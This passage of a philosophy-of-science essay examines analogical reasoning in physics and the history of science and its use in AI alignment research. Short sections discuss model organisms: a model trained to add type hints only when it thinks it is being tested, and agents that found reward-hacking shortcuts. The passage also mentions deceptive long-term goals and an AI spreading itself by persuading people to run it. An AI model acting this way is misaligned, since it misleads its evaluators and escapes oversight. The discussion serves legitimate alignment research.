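Radin Dardashti, Karim Thébault and Eric Winsberg argued in 2017 that such experiments can confirm Hawking's prediction, given the premise that the effect is universal, meaning that it does not depend on what the system is made of at small scales. Physicists can support this premise with theory and by finding the same effect in several different materials.

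Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, reply that the argument assumes what it sets out to prove, because it needs the further premise that real black holes fit the theory from which Hawking derived the radiation. Experiments on fluids can show that anything which fits the theory will radiate, but they can't show that black holes fit it, and physicists wanted to detect the radiation partly to find out whether they do.

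Dardashti and his co-authors, joined by Stephan Hartmann, also made their case in terms of probability. Suppose there is a 60% chance that black holes fit the theory if the effect is universal, and a 40% chance if it isn't. If universality starts at 50%, the chance that black holes fit is also 50%. Now suppose that laboratory results raise universality to 90%:

0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 58%

Even certainty about universality would raise the figure only to 60%. If the two questions were unrelated, both chances would be 50%, and no number of experiments would change the figure.

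Crowther and colleagues object that anyone who assumes such a link has already assumed part of the conclusion. This objection seems too strong, since someone might have independent reasons to believe in the link. But they are right that work on fluids can't provide those reasons, and the link limits how much the experiments can show.

In *What is so special about analogue simulations?*, Nappo and Cangiotti (2022) defend a position between the two. They think these experiments are ordinary arguments from material analogy, in Hesse's sense, and that such arguments can confirm a hypothesis to some degree. Crowther and colleagues agree that analogue experiments can confirm a hypothesis if and only if other analogies can. The two groups still disagree about whether any analogy can make its conclusion more probable, or only worth investigating.

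### What weak teachers can reveal about human ones

Both premises have counterparts in AI. The counterpart of Dardashti and his co-authors' premise would be that a strong student surpasses its teacher no matter what kind of teacher it has. The test with equally accurate labels counts against this, because the result depended heavily on which errors the teacher made. Small language models can therefore stand in for people only if their errors are about as easy to predict as people's.

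Burns and colleagues list among their plan's assumptions that superhuman systems will already have a usable concept of what people want, which is the counterpart of Crowther and colleagues' premise. They also assume that pretrained models won't already have long-term goals that lead them to deceive their trainers. Experiments with today's models can't establish either assumption for systems that developers may build quite differently.

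Researchers are still in a better position than the physicists, because they can already study half of their target, human errors. For example, beginners could judge moves in difficult chess positions, where a chess program supplies far better answers than any person could. If a model trained on the beginners' judgements merely repeated their mistakes, that would be strong evidence that imitation is a problem with human teachers too. If the model avoided those mistakes, that would be weaker evidence that imitation isn't a problem, since chess has an objective winner and the model may have read many games by good players.

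Researchers will also get access to stronger systems gradually. They can use results from small models to predict how well a method will work on the next model, and then check. The attempt with Sonnet 4 was one such check, and the improvement did not carry over. A longer record of these checks would show how far results usually carry over to stronger models. The record would be least useful if capability jumped sharply, or once nobody could tell whether the stronger system's answers were right.

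### Model organisms

Biologists study human diseases in model organisms such as mice, and alignment researchers have borrowed the term for a model deliberately given a flaw. One example is the model from the previous section that adds type hints to its code only when it thinks it is being tested. The relation researchers hope will carry over is that a method for detecting or removing the implanted flaw will also work on a similar flaw that arose on its own.

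The greatest threat to this relation is that implanted and natural flaws have different origins. Researchers can implant a flaw by training a finished model further on examples of the bad behaviour, which may leave a narrow habit separate from the model's other behaviour. A natural flaw that developed over the whole of training might be bound up with abilities that the developers want to keep. A method could then easily remove the implanted flaw but fail on the natural one. Researchers may also train in a flaw so thoroughly that it is harder to remove than a natural one.

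The best way to find out is to compare the two directly, and some natural examples already exist. Wen and colleagues did not ask their agents to cheat, but the agents found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was often correct, and that they could guess which computer programs were right by grouping them by which model had written them. Researchers could deliberately train another model to take such shortcuts, develop a detector for it, and test whether the detector also catches the agents that found the shortcuts by themselves.

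## Whether a mapping can be fixed too early

Writing out a full mapping requires saying what corresponds to each part of the source, which nobody may know early in an inquiry. A researcher who must complete the mapping before using the comparison may guess at some correspondences and delete others that would have proved useful. Some philosophers of science think the undecided correspondences are the most valuable part of an analogy.

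### The case for leaving things open

Hesse began *Models and Analogies in Science* with an imagined dialogue between a follower of Duhem and a follower of the physicist Norman Campbell. Duhem thought that physicists could discard a model once they had their equations, while Campbell held that a theory must "display an analogy" to be valuable. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Campbell wrote that many other theories could have explained the same laws as Joseph Fourier's theory of how heat spreads, and that only its analogy set Fourier's apart.

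Hesse's defender of models also argues that models help theories grow. Equations that fit the known cases give physicists little guidance on extending a theory to new ones, whereas a model's open items give them places to look. If Maxwell had deleted every open item from the neutral analogy because he couldn't justify it, he would have kept the explanation of pressure but lost the prediction about friction. This is a good reason to keep open items, but it doesn't count against listing them.

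The philosopher Richard Boyd argued in *Metaphor and theory change* (1979) that some metaphors help scientists develop theories, even in fairly mature sciences. He called these metaphors "theory-constitutive". Scientists use them when they have no literal statement to use instead. His main example was the comparison of the mind to a computer. Psychologists talked about storing and retrieving memories long before they could say what in the brain corresponded to a storage location. Boyd thought that such terms can refer to something real from the start, and that research gradually fits the language to the causes at work.

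On this view, scientists can use a metaphor well without first agreeing on what the two things share. Boyd discusses the earlier philosopher Max Black, who also denied that a metaphor succeeds only by conveying specific similarities. *Reference Failure and Scientific Realism* (2010) considers this flexibility an advantage, because when scientists believe they have found a new cause, a metaphor describes it well enough for them to begin research.

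People called language models' confident false statements "hallucinations", for example, before anyone could explain them. Researchers could collect and study examples without deciding what corresponded to the fever or drug that makes a person hallucinate.

Some vague terms turn out less well. In *Are Scientific Analogies Metaphors?*, Gentner (1981) lists partly metaphorical terms from psychology, such as "memory capacity" and "depth of processing". She thinks some of the field's metaphors led to deep research while others gave only a false sense of comfort. Boyd's defence also works best when scientists can examine the target, because their findings then force them to correct the metaphor. A metaphor for an AI system that nobody has built, however, can stay vague for years.

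### The alchemists' egg

Gentner and Jeziorski (1993), in *The shift from metaphor to analogy in Western science*, make the opposing case from history. Alchemists compared almost everything to almost everything else. One Greek manuscript likens the philosopher's stone, which was supposed to turn other metals into gold, to an egg. It says the egg contains the four elements, but it matches the shell to earth, the white to water and the oily part to fire, and calls the yolk a sulphate, which leaves no part for air. It then compares the egg to a seed with a skin, flesh, soul and breath, and counts both the white and the yolk as flesh.

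Some alchemists later decided that matter had three principles instead of four elements. They kept the egg comparison but divided the egg into shell, white and yolk. If the comparison could still work after that change, it had probably never depended on the number of elements.

The alchemists also paired metals with planets and colours, for a different reason in each case. Gold went with the sun because both are yellow. Lead went with Saturn because both seemed heavy and slow, and Saturn went with black because it was thought to rule death, which resembles night. Any extra connection, of whatever kind, made a match seem stronger to them.

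The chemist Robert Boyle used many comparisons too, but in a book of 1690 he used them all to support one relation, that many small things can move a large one if they can get inside it. His readers doubted that tiny particles could have large effects, since dust settles on things without moving them. Boyle described ants carrying off a heap of eggs that a few of them could never have dragged away together. Each ant gets in among the eggs and takes one. Wind similarly strips a tree by passing between its leaves. Boyle thought dust has no such effect because it cannot get inside.

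This history is weaker evidence against loose comparison than it appears. Alchemists knew less chemistry than Boyle, hoped to purify their souls as well as their metals, and often wanted to be obscure. Paracelsus, a leading alchemist, wrote of one recipe that if the reader did not understand it, so much the better. Gentner and Jeziorski doubt that these differences explain everything, because scholars argued openly about how to use analogies between about 1570 and 1640. But they can't tell whether the new rules for analogy improved science or resulted from its improvement. They also acknowledge that alchemists discovered many useful compounds and alloys.

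Some critics of alchemy wanted to give up analogies altogether, much as Barnett would in arguments about AI. The physician Daniel Sennert objected that any two things, however alike, differ in some way. That is true, but the objection would have ruled out Boyle's ant analogy as well as the egg analogy.

### Kepler and the sun's power

Kepler loved analogies but criticised the alchemists. He wrote in 1608 that he too played with symbols, but "I do not forget that I am playing". *Analogical Reasoning and Conceptual Change* (Gentner, Brem and colleagues, 1997) traces the analogy he worked on longest, between light and whatever moves the planets.

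In 1596 Kepler noticed that the outer planets take longer to go round the sun than their longer paths alone would explain, so they must move more slowly. He reasoned that either each planet had its own moving soul, weaker the farther it was from the sun, or a single soul in the sun moved them all and its influence weakened with distance. Light gave him an example of an influence that weakens with distance without any of it being lost.

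Kepler concluded from eclipses that the power moving the planets was not light itself, and he also dealt with two other differences between them. He believed that light lit up a planet instantly, whereas moving a planet took time. He explained this by distinguishing an influence's arrival from its effect. Both influences could arrive instantly, but light only has to brighten a surface, while the power has to move a whole body. He added that light also needs time when it acts on matter, as when it bleaches colours.

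The other difference was in how quickly the two influences weaken. Light from the sun spreads over a sphere, whose area is 4πr² at distance r, so at twice the distance it is a quarter as strong. Kepler needed a power that would be half as strong, because he shared the general belief that a planet's speed is proportional to the push it receives. He argued that the power acts only in the plane at right angles to the sun's axis, and so spreads round a circle of length 2πr:

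strength of light ∝ 1/(4πr²)

strength of the sun's power ∝ 1/(2πr)

This repair was ingenious but wrong. Planets need no push to keep moving. The sun pulls them inwards, and its pull weakens with the square of the distance, as light does. In 1645 the astronomer Ismaël Boulliau objected that a power like Kepler's, if it existed at all, ought to weaken in the same way. Kepler had settled this item too early because of a mistaken belief about motion, but he had written out his reasoning, so Boulliau could see which step to challenge.

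Kepler's changing vocabulary supports Boyd's view. In 1621 he added notes to his 1596 book telling readers to replace "soul" with "force", and explained that the likeness to light had helped to change his mind. A complete mapping in 1596 would have got the most important entry wrong. Gentner and colleagues nevertheless conclude that scientific creativity needs fairly firm descriptions, which people then alter in limited ways. Kepler could revise "soul" without starting again because he had already stated how the influence depended on distance. But he is only one case, and Gentner and colleagues chose him partly because he left full accounts of his reasoning.

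### Rich but unclear

Gentner proposed several ways to describe a comparison apart from whether it is true. Four of them distinguish the alchemists' egg from a comparison the engineer Sadi Carnot made in 1824. He compared a heat engine, in which heat passes from a hot body to a cold one, to a waterfall.

| Measure | The egg | Carnot's waterfall |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity: does each item have one definite counterpart? | No, since the white and the yolk are both flesh | Yes, since height corresponds to temperature difference and water to heat |
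| Richness: how much carries over? | A great deal, including elements, metals and the soul | Little |
| Systematicity: do the items form a connected system? | Hardly, since most matches stand alone | Yes, since power depends on both the height and the amount that falls |
| Scope: how wide a range of cases does it cover? | Almost anything with parts | Every heat engine, whatever substance the heat acts on |

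Gentner asked people to rate scientific and literary comparisons. Clarity was crucial to their judgements of scientific merit, but richness hardly mattered. Both contributed to literary merit, though neither was essential. These ratings show what people value in a comparison, but they don't show which comparisons lead to discoveries.

The preference makes sense, though. When Romeo says that Juliet is the sun, he may mean that she is warm, that his life revolves around her, or that she brings the morning. The line is better for having all three meanings, but in an explanation each would lead to a different prediction. Gentner points out that an analogy becomes unfalsifiable if its defender can answer any objection by switching to another meaning.

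A popular drawing of language models has the same ambiguity. It shows a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, wearing a smiling mask. The mask clearly stands for the training that makes a model polite. The monster could stand for the model's strangeness, for the many characters it can imitate, or for hidden hostility, since Lovecraft's shoggoths were slaves who rebelled. The drawing works as a joke under any of these readings, but someone who uses it to argue that models will turn on their developers needs evidence that models are hostile, not just that they are strange.

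### Sound waves and hydrogen

A clear comparison can still be wrong about the cause. The physicists who compared hydrogen to a tuning fork knew exactly what to look for, which was frequencies of light that were whole-number multiples of a lowest one. In 1871 George Johnstone Stoney reported that three of hydrogen's four visible lines fitted a single lowest frequency, whose wavelength would be about 13,126 nanometres:

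| Hydrogen line | Wavelength (nanometres) | Multiple of the lowest frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 656.3 | 20.00 |
| Blue-green | 486.1 | 27.00 |
| Blue | 434.0 | 30.24 |
| Violet | 410.2 | 32.00 |

Three such close matches are less impressive than they look, because someone free to choose the lowest frequency, and to use multiples as high as 32, can fit a few lines quite easily. In 1881 Arthur Schuster compared the number of matches in several spectra with the number expected by chance, and found no good evidence for the theory.

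Four years later Johann Balmer published a formula that fits all four lines. In the units of the table, it gives:

multiple = 36 − 144/n², for n = 3, 4, 5 and 6

Three of the results are whole numbers only because 144 is divisible by 9, 16 and 36. It is not divisible by 25, so the blue line is at 30.24. In 1913 Niels Bohr explained the formula by proposing that an atom gives off light when it drops from one energy level to another. Each frequency therefore depends on the difference between two levels and is not an overtone.

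The comparison with sound gave physicists a reason to measure frequencies precisely and look for patterns in them, and the measurements remained useful after the explanation failed. If they had said only that atoms were somehow musical, no one would have seen 30.24 as a problem. But the comparison also kept some physicists looking for harmonics for years. The Encyclopedia warns of a worse outcome, in which researchers keep producing data that fit a misleading analogy and so never discover that it is wrong. Comparing results with chance, as Schuster did, is a good defence against this.

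### Listing an item without deciding it

Carnot's analogy between heat and a waterfall shows how to state a mapping while leaving part of it open. A waterfall's power is exactly proportional to its height. Carnot wrote that the power of heat surely increases with the temperature difference, "but we do not know whether it is proportional". He said he would examine later whether the same heat would produce more power falling from 100 to 50 degrees than from 50 to 0.

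The modern answer comes from the formula for the most work W that an engine can get from an amount of heat Q:

W = Q × (T_hot − T_cold) / T_hot

Temperatures here are in kelvins, which start at absolute zero, so 0°C is about 273 K. From 1,000 joules of heat, the higher fall yields at most about 134 joules of work and the lower fall about 155. Carnot also concluded that the lower fall yields more, though he relied on questionable data.

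However, he had paired water with the wrong thing. All the water that enters a mill comes out again, whereas an engine turns some of its heat into work. What passes undiminished through an ideal engine is entropy, S = Q/T_hot, a quantity that physicists did not define until 1865. Written with entropy, the formula becomes:

W = S × (T_hot − T_cold)

For a given amount of entropy, the work is exactly proportional to the temperature difference, just as in a waterfall. So the answer to Carnot's question depends on what corresponds to water, and nobody in 1824 had a word for entropy, the right counterpart. Boyd's account would lead us to expect this difficulty. People can mark an item as open only if they can describe it. Carnot could not have included entropy in his mapping, but his mistake came from the accepted theory of heat, not from writing the mapping down.

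A mapping can be explicit without being complete. It can list a relation as undecided, preferably with a note on what would settle the question, as long as no conclusion depends on whether that relation carries over.

Someone who compares AI to an engineered virus, for example, can leave open what the host corresponds to while asking whether a released model could spread. But a proposal to contain AI by inspecting large data centres assumes that the host is a large computer. If an AI might instead spread by persuading people to run it, the speaker has to decide what the host corresponds to before proposing inspections.

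### What early mapping might cost

If a researcher considers twenty comparisons in a month and each mapping takes three hours to write, she will spend 60 hours on mappings, mostly for ideas she will soon drop. It would be more sensible to wait to write a mapping until the comparison starts to affect which experiments she runs or what she claims in public. A witness asking a legislature to act on a comparison has already reached that stage.

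It is harder to estimate how many ideas are lost by fixing a mapping too early. A researcher who has to defend every line of a mapping may abandon a strange comparison before she finds out what is good about it, or may keep only the lines that her colleagues will accept. Gentner and Jeziorski report general agreement that unruly metaphors help discovery, but they give no data on how much. We can't estimate it from their history either, because it doesn't show what the alchemists would have discovered if they had to write careful mappings, or what Kepler would have discovered if he didn't.

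Gentner and colleagues describe more relevant evidence from the psychologist Kevin Dunbar, who observed microbiology laboratories. In the laboratories that made the most progress, members used many different analogies, took them seriously, and extended them in group discussions. Most of these analogies compared closely related things, such as similar organisms or diseases. This suggests that careful analysis need not leave researchers with fewer ideas. But good laboratories may simply do more of everything, and researchers who discuss an analogy have not necessarily written a mapping.

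A direct test would give research teams the same unfamiliar problem. Half the teams would write a mapping for each comparison at their first meeting, and the other half would wait a month. Judges who didn't know which teams had waited could then count the hypotheses that each team proposed, tested and confirmed. If the early teams proposed fewer hypotheses but confirmed just as many, they would have lost mainly bad ideas. Even a large experiment could miss the most serious loss, that of an idea as valuable as Kepler's, because such ideas are too rare to turn up in a month.
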